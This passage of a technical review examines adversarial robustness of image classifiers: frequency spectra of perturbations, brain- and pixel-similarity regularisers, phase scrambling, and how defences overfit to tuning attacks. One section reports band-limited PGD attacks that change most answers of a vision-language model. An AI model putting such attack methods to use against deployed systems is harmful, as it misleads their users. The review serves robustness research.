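| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations are a particular problem only for large natural images, because small ones lack a rich range of frequencies. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate image size, because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests also used different adversarial training methods and attack budgets. The CIFAR-10 test didn't include mid, high or random masks, so it can't show whether low frequencies are more effective than others for the same number of coefficients.

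The success rates also need correcting, because they appear to include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The CIFAR-10 model misclassified 12.9% of clean images, and the success rate in the last column is 14.4%. Subtracting the clean errors leaves 41.7 percentage points for the unrestricted white-box attack and 13.6 for the 4 × 4 version. Perturbing only the lowest-frequency 1.6% of the coefficients therefore produced about a third of the full effect.

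### Both bands break a vision-language model

Wani and colleagues applied band-limited PGD to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 400 multiple-choice questions and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PGD | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low-frequency PGD | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High-frequency PGD | 82.25% | 94.75% |

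Neither the attack success rate nor the share of answers that changed translates directly into robust accuracy. About 95% of answers changed under every attack, but some may have gone from wrong to right. If the success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, it includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. In the main experiments on the same benchmark, the model's accuracy on unaltered images was only 61.7%.

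The low and high bands differ by 13 questions out of 400, which is small enough to be chance. High-frequency PGD succeeded on four more questions than unrestricted PGD, so there were at least four questions where the unrestricted attack failed to find a successful perturbation within its budget.

Random band-limited noise changed about half the answers in every band. This is surprisingly high, given that rotating the image changed 12.2% of answers in the main experiments. A control run with no noise would help interpret it.

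Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive across the spectrum, which agrees with Sharma and colleagues' view that undefended models have weaknesses well beyond the low frequencies. But at 8/255 all three attacks changed nearly every answer, so a difference between bands would be hard to detect. Using smaller budgets, or measuring the minimum perturbation in each band, would give a more sensitive comparison.

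## Does relying on low frequencies explain why a regularised model is robust?

The regularisers that match image similarities in mouse cortex or in pixels don't use adversarial attacks, so it isn't obvious why they should make a network harder to fool. One proposed explanation is that they make the network rely more on low spatial frequencies. On this account, small perturbations can completely change the fine texture that an ordinary network partly relies on, but they barely alter the broad shapes that a regularised network uses. If that were the whole explanation, any method that made a network rely on low frequencies to the same degree would make it equally robust, without the need for brain recordings.

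### The spectra of minimum perturbations

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, using a ResNet-18 they trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 with the mouse-cortex regulariser. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a preselected wrong answer and computed its Fourier spectrum. The half-power frequency of these spectra, below which half of the power lies, was 0.316 cycles per pixel for the regularised model and 0.442 for the baseline, or about 10 and 14 cycles across the image. It would be about 0.40 for a perturbation with equal power at every frequency, so the regularised model's perturbations are weighted towards low frequencies and the baseline's towards high ones.

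The shift was much weaker for another brain-derived regulariser, which trains a network to predict neural responses in monkey visual cortex as a side task. On greyscale Tiny ImageNet, the half-power frequency was 0.306 with this regulariser and 0.316 without it, a difference smaller than either standard deviation. Yet the smallest perturbations that fooled the network were over a third larger with the regulariser. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey cortex encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. The neurons' typical preferred frequency was 2.7 cycles per image in the mouse experiment and 16.3 in the monkey experiment.

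Li and colleagues also compared 17 colour CIFAR-10 models, most of them from RobustBench. Every model built for robustness to attacks or corruptions had a lower half-power frequency than the baselines, and models with lower half-power frequencies tended to need larger perturbations to change their predictions. Two adversarially trained ImageNet models and six trained to resist corruptions followed the same trend.

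### Hybrid images

Li and colleagues also measured frequency preference without an attack, using hybrid images:

1. Take two images from different classes, such as a cat and a truck.
2. Choose a mixing frequency. Keep the cat's Fourier coefficients up to that frequency and the truck's coefficients above it.
3. Transform the combined coefficients back into an image and classify it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and mixing frequencies, recording how often the model chooses each of the two classes.

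The hybrid is almost entirely truck when the mixing frequency is very low and almost entirely cat when it is high. The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which the model is equally likely to choose either. It was 0.371 for the mouse-regularised model and 0.528 for the baseline. These are fractions of the highest frequency that the pixel grid can represent in one direction, which is 16 cycles for CIFAR-10, so the reversal frequencies were about 6 and 8.4 cycles. At a mixing frequency of 7 cycles, the regularised model would choose the cat more often than the truck, and the baseline would do the opposite. The monkey regulariser again had a smaller effect, lowering the reversal frequency from 0.426 to 0.376.

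The test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its result. But the test measures which of two conflicting signals determines the model's answer, not how much either signal must change to change that answer. A model could classify hybrids by the cat's outline and still misclassify an ordinary cat after a slight low-frequency perturbation.

### Blurring, and a target without brain data

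Li and colleagues imposed a low-frequency preference directly by placing a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network behind it. A blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). Their blur, with σ = 1.5, keeps about 84% of the amplitude of a wave with two cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, 50% with four cycles and 6% with eight. The blurred model had about 90% clean accuracy and was more robust than the baseline to attacks and common corruptions. When the blur was too strong, accuracy on corrupted images fell again.

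This supports the hypothesis, but unlike a regulariser, the blur is still applied at test time, where it shrinks high-frequency perturbations before they reach the network. Shao and colleagues add that a blurring layer changes the gradients used in training and in white-box attacks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of frequency.

Attias and colleagues found a similar shift with their pixel-similarity regulariser, so the shift doesn't depend on brain data. Masked gradients probably didn't cause it either, because the perturbations came from Boundary Attack. A likelier reason is that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the pixel similarity of two photographs depends mainly on their broad light and dark areas. The regulariser didn't improve robustness to SimBA, so a low-frequency profile doesn't guarantee robustness to every attack.

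### What a perturbation's spectrum measures

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo proved that the Fourier transform of the input gradient, scaled to preserve energy, is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. If the loss is linear, an ℓ2 attack moves along the gradient, so the perturbation has exactly the gradient's spectrum. If the loss is twice as sensitive to one wave as to another, the perturbation contains the first wave at twice the amplitude of the second, and so at four times the power. In their experiments, the spectra of PGD perturbations closely resembled those of the models' gradients.

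White-box attacks adapt their frequencies to the target. Huang and colleagues used low-pass filtering to restore much of an ordinary network's accuracy on attacked images. The same filtering raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than a percentage point, even when it kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients. The harmful part of the perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network was therefore at low frequencies. A low-frequency spectrum is evidence about where a model is weak, as well as about which parts of the image it uses.

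The spectrum of a perturbation also depends on the attack. The sign step in an ℓ∞ attack adds frequencies that the gradient lacked. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs images through the decoder of an image generator, and its perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while those of two pixel-based attacks extended to higher frequencies. Shao and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles with PGD at three budgets, ℓ2 PGD and FGSM. This similarity is reassuring, but all of these attacks follow gradients in pixel space. Anyone comparing spectra should use the same attack on every model.

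The spectrum of a single attack can also fail to show a model's weaknesses at other frequencies. Wani and colleagues, for example, fooled a vision-language model in both frequency bands.

### Low-frequency models that are not robust

If relying on low frequencies were enough to make a network robust, a network trained only on low-pass filtered images would be robust. Huang, Lin and colleagues trained such a network in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), using CIFAR-10 images that kept only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency coefficients. The table compares it with two other networks of the same architecture. The middle columns give accuracy on filtered test images that were not attacked, and the last column gives accuracy on images attacked at 8/255.

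| Training | Clean | 16 × 16 coefficients kept | 8 × 8 coefficients kept | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.43% | 46.71% | 17.93% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass images | 92.03% | 91.45% | 45.29% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 81.98% | 78.63% | 57.82% | 51.69% |

The network trained on low-pass images lost only 0.6 points when the filter removed three-quarters of the coefficients, so it barely used the ones removed. PGD perturbations against it were also more concentrated at low frequencies than those against the ordinary network, but it had almost no robustness at 8/255. A smaller benefit may not show at this budget, because a regulariser that doubled the average minimum perturbation from 1/255 to 2/255 would also score close to zero. But low-frequency reliance clearly does not explain the 51.69% that adversarial training achieved.

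*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* provides a less extreme case, a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). In the paper's experiments, PGD perturbations against this classifier had a frequency profile like those against an adversarially trained model. The classifier was more robust than an ordinary one at small perturbation budgets, but it was not competitive without adversarial training.

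Even ordinarily trained networks have low-frequency profiles on some datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that PGD already perturbed low to middle frequencies when attacking ordinarily trained Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet models. Adversarial training concentrated the perturbations further, but it moved them down from high frequencies only on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under PGD for an ordinary Tiny ImageNet network, so its low-frequency weaknesses did not indicate robustness.

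### The "human channel"

In another version of the hypothesis, middle frequencies matter most. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had 14 people and 76 networks sort photographs into 16 categories. They added noise in one octave-wide frequency band at a time and estimated how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the person or network must depend on that band.

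People relied on a one-octave band of frequencies, about 28 to 56 cycles per image, which Subramanian and colleagues call the human channel. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that people ignored still caused the networks to make errors. The researchers suggested that narrowing a network's channel to the human width might make it more robust.

Subramanian and colleagues' own data give this suggestion little support. Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, stronger training increased both accuracy under PGD and channel width. Adversarial training evidently caused both changes, but that doesn't show whether channel width affects robustness, and they left the causal question open. Their test also used random noise rather than an attack.

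### A near-perfect correlation

Shao and colleagues tried to distinguish the low-frequency explanation from the human-channel one. They began with seven ResNet-18 networks trained to match human brain activity while classifying images from 50 ImageNet classes. Each network matched a different region along the visual pathway, and those matched to later regions were generally more robust. The comparison also included a baseline and three controls with random or shuffled targets.

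For each of six frequency bands, the researchers compared the change from baseline in the band's share of a network's PGD perturbation power with the network's gain in robustness. The two had a clear rank correlation in four of the bands.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks besides the baseline, a rank correlation of 0.98 means the two rankings differ only by two swaps of neighbouring networks. On this evidence alone, the human channel seems to explain the robustness almost completely.

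But there are two reasons to interpret the four correlations cautiously. First, they are not independent, because the shares of power add up to 100% and a fall above 56 cycles must come with a rise elsewhere. Second, the networks form a sequence from controls through early visual regions to late ones, so any property that changes steadily along this sequence will correlate strongly with robustness, whether or not it contributes to robustness.

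### Phase scrambling

To test whether relying on particular frequencies causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on chosen frequency bands. Each Fourier coefficient has an amplitude, which is the strength of a wave, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. Edges and shapes appear where the crests of many waves line up. Randomising the phases in a band therefore destroys its shapes but leaves its energy unchanged, so the band no longer helps the network identify the object.

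For each frequency, a mask value M between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original phase φ survives. With a random phase φᵣ, the new phase is

φ′ = angle of [M·e^(iφ) + (1 − M)·e^(iφᵣ)]

If φ is 0° and φᵣ is 90°, then φ′ is 0° for M = 1, 45° for M = 0.5 and 90° for M = 0. The amplitude stays the same. Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and tested on natural images.

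They preferred scrambling to filtering because a network trained partly on filtered images can still use the removed frequencies in images that contain them. In their tests, filtering shifted the spectra less precisely and did not improve robustness. Scrambling raised the share of perturbation power in the intended bands. They measured robustness by the area under the accuracy curve for PGD budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

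| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Low frequencies, in three versions | Equal or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

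Training networks to favour the band with the 0.98 correlation directly made them less robust. Adding a low-frequency preference did not restore their robustness, although the combined profile was closer to that of the brain-guided networks.

Relying on low frequencies did help, but robustness did not rise in proportion to the shift. For a fairer comparison with the brain-guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained two low-frequency networks with a closely matched recipe. One shifted towards low frequencies about twice as far as the seven guided networks, yet was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far, but was only as robust as a guided network with a minimal low-frequency shift. If relying on low frequencies were the main cause of robustness, both should have been at least as robust as the guided networks.

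Phase scrambling teaches a network which frequency band to use but not which features within it, so the brain-guided networks may still be robust because of particular features that happen to lie at low or middle frequencies. Shao and colleagues consider this possible, and favour an explanation based on how the networks arrange images in their internal representations. Training on scrambled images may also lower ordinary accuracy, which would reduce the area under the curve even if the network were no easier to perturb. Finally, scrambling changes only the training data, so it does not test frequency preferences built into the architecture, such as those in Li and colleagues' blurred model.

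The experiments also covered only one architecture and used only PGD to measure robustness. They used human brain data and ImageNet photographs, so low frequencies could matter more for the mouse regulariser on CIFAR-10, where the spectral shift was large. Nobody has yet shown that a low-frequency shift of the same size, produced by other means, gives the same robustness there.

### Explaining and ranking models by frequency

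A frequency profile shows how a model's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies, not its total amount. Krishnamachari et al. and Shao et al. both normalise their measures by total power. Halving a model's gradient at every frequency therefore leaves the profile unchanged but, to first order, doubles the minimum perturbation.

In the invented example below, the loss is linear, the same rise in loss changes every model's answer, and perturbations are measured in ℓ2. The smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer is then inversely proportional to the size of its whole gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient sizes in the two bands.

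| Model | Low-band gradient | High-band gradient | Low-frequency share of power | Minimum perturbation, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 4 | 36% | 1.0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 90% | 1.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 36% | 10.0 |
| C | 4.74 | 1.58 | 90% | 1.0 |

Model B is by far the most robust, but it has the same frequency profile as the baseline. Models A and C share a low-frequency profile, but this does not make C more robust. Ranking the models by profile would therefore rank B the same as the baseline and C the same as A.

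Model A also illustrates why a shift to low frequencies may improve robustness only modestly. If a share s of the gradient's power lies at low frequencies, removing the rest multiplies the minimum perturbation by 1/√s. For the baseline, that factor is 1.67, which is the most that suppressing the high frequencies can achieve. For a model whose perturbations follow its gradient, removing everything above the half-power frequency would increase the minimum perturbation by only 41%. If an attack were confined to low frequencies, A would be exactly as easy to fool as the baseline.

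Comparing half-power frequencies across datasets is even less informative. For example, the mouse-regularised CIFAR-10 network and the undefended Tiny ImageNet baseline both had a half-power frequency of 0.316. Within one dataset and architecture, a lower value is consistent with the claim that a regulariser reduced sensitivity to fine detail. An evaluator should also measure minimum perturbations separately in each band to support that claim, which would distinguish A from C. The evaluator would need to produce a similar frequency shift without the regulariser, and find a similar gain in robustness, to argue that the shift caused the robustness.

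## What goes wrong when a defence is tested on the attack it was tuned for?

A model can resist one attack but fail against another with the same budget because it has been overfitted to the first. This happens when developers train the model on the attack's perturbations, use the attack's results to choose settings or checkpoints, or design the defence around something the attack relies on, such as its loss function. Testing with a held-out attack, one that nobody used to train, tune or select any model in the comparison, can reveal the overfitting.

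If the held-out attack uses the same norm and budget as the original claim and still lowers accuracy, the claimed robustness was too high. If it uses another norm, or rotates the image, the original claim may be true but narrow.

### Training on the attack

Kannan and colleagues describe earlier work on ImageNet in which adversarial training with single-step attacks protected a network against other single-step attacks but made no difference against iterative ones.

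Adversarial logit pairing used iterative attacks in training, but these were similar to the short attacks used to test it. Both sets of attacks tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class. Under the test attacks, the method reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 24 points above adversarial training without pairing.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the code for logit pairing. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation script from 20 to 100 sharply lowered the network's accuracy. They also ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, with random target classes and the original budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a successful attack, accuracy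 was 0.1%. An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, so logit pairing had made the attack take longer without making the network more robust.

The 0.6% and 27.9% figures come from different networks, so the first doesn't strictly replace the second. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published numbers came from unreleased models. Mosbach and colleagues note that the released network's classification loss used only clean images, whereas the original paper mainly recommended combining logit pairing with training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

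The released network's training objective was

L(x) + α · D(z(x), z(x + δ))

where D measures the difference between the clean and attacked logits. Engstrom and colleagues point out two departures from standard adversarial training. The classification loss never sees the perturbed image, and δ pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class instead of away from the correct one. The network therefore doesn't train on the most harmful perturbation in the budget, and resisting a push towards one class doesn't imply resisting a push towards any of the others. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training on untargeted attacks gave higher robust accuracy.

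They also trained the recommended mixture themselves, which gives a better idea of what pairing is worth. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 16/255.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps, 1 start | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Clean images with pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |

Pairing added 3.2 points to the mixture under both attacks. On Tiny ImageNet it added 4.1 points under the stronger attack. So the method may well help, but by a few points rather than 24. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even this smaller gain reflected robustness or a loss surface that their attack still couldn't search properly.

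Kannan and colleagues had themselves shown the same weakness in another defence, ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations transferred from other models. It had 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet against transfer attacks computed on models with at most two-step adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 47.1% when the perturbations were computed on a network with adversarial logit pairing, which had been trained against attacks with more steps.

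### Robustness to one norm and not another

Adversarial training can protect a network against the attack used in training but against little else. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, on ℓ1 perturbations of up to 2000/255, or on both. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 attack can change seven values by their full range. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 would add up to 12,288/255, about six times the ℓ1 limit. The two attacks therefore produce very different perturbations. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

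| Training attack | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network leads the ℓ1-trained one by almost 18 points when tested only on ℓ∞ attacks, but trails it by almost 37 when the attacker may use either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 perturbations. Its 71.0% accuracy is correct, but only for ℓ∞ perturbations. Small rotations and shifts did even more damage. The same network's accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between these and ℓ∞ noise.

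Tramèr and Boneh argue that some of this conflict is unavoidable, and prove it for a simple two-class problem. One strong feature equals +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Many weak features each lean slightly towards the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and an average lean of 0.02, their sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every feature by 0.04 can move the sum's average from 200 to −200, but can't flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but moves the sum by only 2. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that none can average better than 50% accuracy against these two attacks. Real images may not behave like this, but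 the CIFAR-10 results fit the pattern.

Training on both kinds of attack helped. A network that always trained on the more harmful of the two perturbations kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose the norm. The separately trained networks suggest a ceiling of 66.2%, so covering both norms lowered accuracy by about 5 points. However, robustness to individual attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to their combinations. A similar network trained on ℓ∞ noise and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one of them, but 56.0% when the attacker blended a weaker version of each.

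Testing a network in a norm it was not trained on can also overstate its robustness. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, the ℓ∞-trained network's first layer learned filters of the form ReLU(c(x − 0.3)), which ignore any pixel value below the training budget of 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack is allowed to push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient is zero until a pixel gets there, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The network therefore looked robust in both norms, but attacks that used only its predicted labels broke it. Training on all three norms produced the same filters, and accuracy under gradient-free attacks was about 50%. Held-out attacks can fail for the same reasons as other attacks, so they need the same checks.

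### Building a defence around one loss function

A method can overfit to an attack that never runs during training, if it borrows the attack's ingredients. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, propose ConjMask, which fine-tunes an ordinary network on partly masked images. For each training image that the network gets wrong, or gets right with low confidence, the method does the following:

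1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Multiply each pixel value by its gradient, after scaling both, and find the pixels where the product is largest in size.
3. Blend those pixels with random values, and train on the result.

Masking is not used at test time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The repaired version, discussed below, adds more loss terms.

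| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask, repaired | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |

With only the first two attacks, ConjMask would seem to beat TRADES by 33 points, with about a fifth of the training time. The close agreement between those attacks is weak evidence of robustness because both climb the cross-entropy loss, and ConjMask used the gradient of that loss to choose its masks. Under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, its accuracy fell to 1.28%. The same change of loss reduced the accuracy of an EfficientNet, a different convolutional design, from 68.28% to 0.20%.

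Zhang and colleagues report this openly and describe the network's robustness as dependent on the attack's objective. That description is generous, because an attacker can freely change the loss. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.28%, and the 77% measures how badly cross-entropy attacks perform on it.

The repair adds a penalty on the spread of the logits, much like logit squeezing, and a term that ties the output on the masked image to the output on a uniform image of the same average brightness. Accuracy under the DLR attack rose to 43.29%, which the paper compares with 42.27% for TRADES. But the repaired network's weakest result is now 36.92%, under the cross-entropy attack, and its robust accuracy can be no higher than its weakest result. By that measure, it is more than 5 points behind TRADES.

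The bound may be loose, because the two attacks may break different images. The cross-entropy attack lowered the repaired network's accuracy by 50.7 points, and the DLR attack lowered it by 44.4. These drops add up to more than the network's clean accuracy of 87.64%, so the totals are compatible with any robust accuracy from 0% to 36.92%. Only the results for each image would narrow the range. The 26-point gap between PGD and Auto-PGD on the same loss is a further sign that the repaired network is hard for attacks to search. For TRADES, the results of all three attacks were within 2 points of each other.

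Zhang and colleagues say that they did not run the full AutoAttack, and that they meant their experiments to test a theory about gradients, not to present a competitive defence. An evaluator who wants to use the method as a regulariser would still have to run targeted, transfer and query-based attacks.

### Choosing the best of many settings

Selection can inflate a score even when no model has trained on the attack and the attack works equally well on all of them. Suppose a team tries 20 values of the strength α, and every resulting model has a measured accuracy of 40% on average over possible test sets. On any one set of n = 1,000 images, chance moves each score by a standard error of

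√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1000) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting will therefore look about 2.9 points better than it is.

In practice the team tests all the settings on the same images, so part of the error is common to all of them. An unusually easy set of images raises every score and doesn't affect which setting wins. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

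1.87 × 1.55 × √(1 − ρ) points

The table gives the inflation for other numbers of settings.

| Settings tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |

With 10,000 images and independent errors, the best of 20 would gain only 0.9 points. Choosing the best checkpoint from a single training run has the same effect, though neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors and so amount to fewer independent tries.

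A point or two matters because the gains reported for many regularisers are about that size. The bias also tends to favour the regularised model, because the baseline has no α to tune and often gets a single try, while the regularised model gets the best of 20. Choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting its accuracy on another removes this bias.

But testing on new images doesn't correct the error that arises when the attack overstates some settings more than others. Suppose all 20 models have a true robust accuracy of 35%, and the attack overstates it by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between settings. The average score is again 40%. The winner now benefits from both lucky images and a weak attack, and its expected score is 46.3% if the two errors are independent. Testing it on new images with the same attack lowers this to 45.0%, which is still 10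 points above its true robust accuracy, and removing that gap requires a better attack.

Selecting models by their accuracy under the tuning attack favours gradient masking. Among equally robust models, it picks the one on which that attack fails most often, as when ten-step PGD favours an unstable TRADES run. Evaluation therefore needs a held-out attack as well as held-out images, and that attack should not share the tuning attack's weaknesses. In the ConjMask experiments, for example, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy had the same weakness as PGD.

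Tuning an attack to a finished model doesn't cause the same problem as tuning a defence to an attack. An adaptive attack designed after training can't influence the model, and if it succeeds, it has found perturbations that do fool the model.

### The similarity regularisers as a case

The cortical and pixel-similarity regularisers use no attack in training, so they can't overfit to one through training. But some test results influenced the pixel version's design. Attias and colleagues first used plain pixel similarity as the target, which helped against Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack but not against FGSM perturbations transferred from an unregularised network. They then added the threshold, which helped against all three. They kept only values of α and the threshold that retained at least 90% of the baseline's clean accuracy and beat the baseline under either random noise or transferred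 FGSM.

| Test | Part in developing the method | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Screened settings | Better |
| FGSM from an unregularised network | Motivated the threshold and screened settings | Better |
| Boundary Attack, 50 steps | Tried on the plain version | Better |
| Common corruptions | None reported | Better on average, most of all at high frequencies |
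| SimBA | None reported | No better |

Choosing the best setting probably inflated the results only slightly here. The same pair of values, α = 10 and a threshold of 0.8, was used for almost every combination of datasets, without an extensive search, and results were averaged over seven training runs. The larger problem is that the tests resemble each other. The high-frequency corruptions are three kinds of noise, including the Gaussian noise used for screening. There was no gain against SimBA, which differs more from the screening tests.

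Fifty steps is also very few for the Boundary Attack. If each step cut the distance to the original image by 1%, the distance after 50 steps would still be 61% of its starting value. The final distance may then depend largely on the starting point. If the attack starts from noise, a network that tolerates noise would get a better score even if it had adversarial examples close to the image. Attias and colleagues ran 10,000 steps to study the perturbations' spectra.

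They report no attack that uses the regularised network's own gradients, so their results show a gain under several black-box tests but not how far the nearest adversarial examples moved. This fits their aims, since they chose black-box attacks as the more realistic threat and wanted to reproduce the benefits of the cortical regulariser without brain recordings, not to compete with adversarial training. They acknowledge that the method falls short of leading defences and does not help against some attacks.

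Gradient attacks do exist for the cortical version. In the original 2019 experiments, Li and colleagues ran PGD with seven step sizes and up to 200 steps, and a gradient-based relative of the Boundary Attack for ℓ2. They kept the best settings for each model. The table gives median minimum perturbations on greyscale CIFAR-10, with the ℓ∞ figures converted to pixel levels.

| Similarity target | ℓ∞, in levels | ℓ2 |
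|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Features of another trained network | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Cortical similarities, shuffled | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Cortical similarities | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Shuffling destroys the link between an image pair and its cortical similarity, yet the shuffled target produced about half the gain in both norms. Without that control, the whole improvement would seem to come from the brain data. All four networks were also fragile, since a change of less than one level per pixel value fooled each of them on half the images. Li and colleagues quote a median of 7.4 levels for adversarial training. They note that their regulariser was not designed for robustness, and that its gains, unlike those of adversarial training, aren't tied to one norm.

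The later study by Li and colleagues found a larger effect, using both PGD and the gradient-based boundary attack with preselected wrong classes. The mean minimum perturbation rose from 1.34/255 for the baseline to 3.09/255 for the cortically regularised network, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.61. The budget at which half the attacks succeeded rose from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255. Aiming at a particular class makes an attack harder, which may explain why both networks look more robust than in 2019, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ratio between them grew from 1.4 to 2.3.

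These figures also say a good deal about the common budget of 8/255, which lies 3.05 standard deviations above the regularised network's mean. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most

1 / (1 + 3.05²) = 9.7%

of its values can lie that far above the mean. With a plausible skewed shape (a log-normal), the share would be about 1.4%. An attacker content with any wrong class would do at least as well, so the network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably close to zero. At 2/255, the same log-normal assumption gives survival rates of about 74% for the regularised network and 14% for the baseline. The regulariser made a real difference to small perturbations, and a test at 8/255 alone would have missed it.

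The pixel version may well behave the same way, since Attias and colleagues found that it matched the cortical version against noise and the Boundary Attack, and that neither helped against SimBA. Running PGD on the pixel version would show whether it does, and would take little compute.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen and multiple attacks

Some benchmarks supply held-out attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet models on attacks not used in their training. They designed four new attacks for it, so that earlier defences could not have been tuned to them. The defences they tested gave little protection, and they conclude that the usual ℓ∞ tests give a narrow measure of robustness.

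MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, covers more combinations. According to Talluri's summary, the benchmark tests 16 models on nine attacks at 20 strengths each, or 180 conditions per model. Accuracy under the worst condition was below random guessing, even where average accuracy over conditions had improved. Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models across several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy.

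Average accuracy across attacks shows how broadly a defence helps, but a defender can't choose which attack to face. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network averaged 40.0% accuracy over ℓ∞ noise and rotations, but its accuracy fell to 8.7% when an attacker could choose between them. Worst-case accuracy, however, depends heavily on the strongest attack included. Any model fails if the perturbation is large enough, so a result below random guessing partly reflects the largest perturbation tested. The results for each attack and strength are more useful than either summary for comparing a regularised model with its baseline.

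A public benchmark also stops being held out once developers tune on it. A defence published after ImageNet-UA may score well because its developers tuned it on the benchmark's attacks, so an evaluator would need to check whether they did.

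## How should a full comparison be run and reported?

Even with a perfect attack, a comparison is unfair if the models differ in more than the regulariser. Ordinary training settings can change robust accuracy by more than many regularisers do, so the evaluator has to match these settings across models before running any attack.

### Training settings that reverse a ranking

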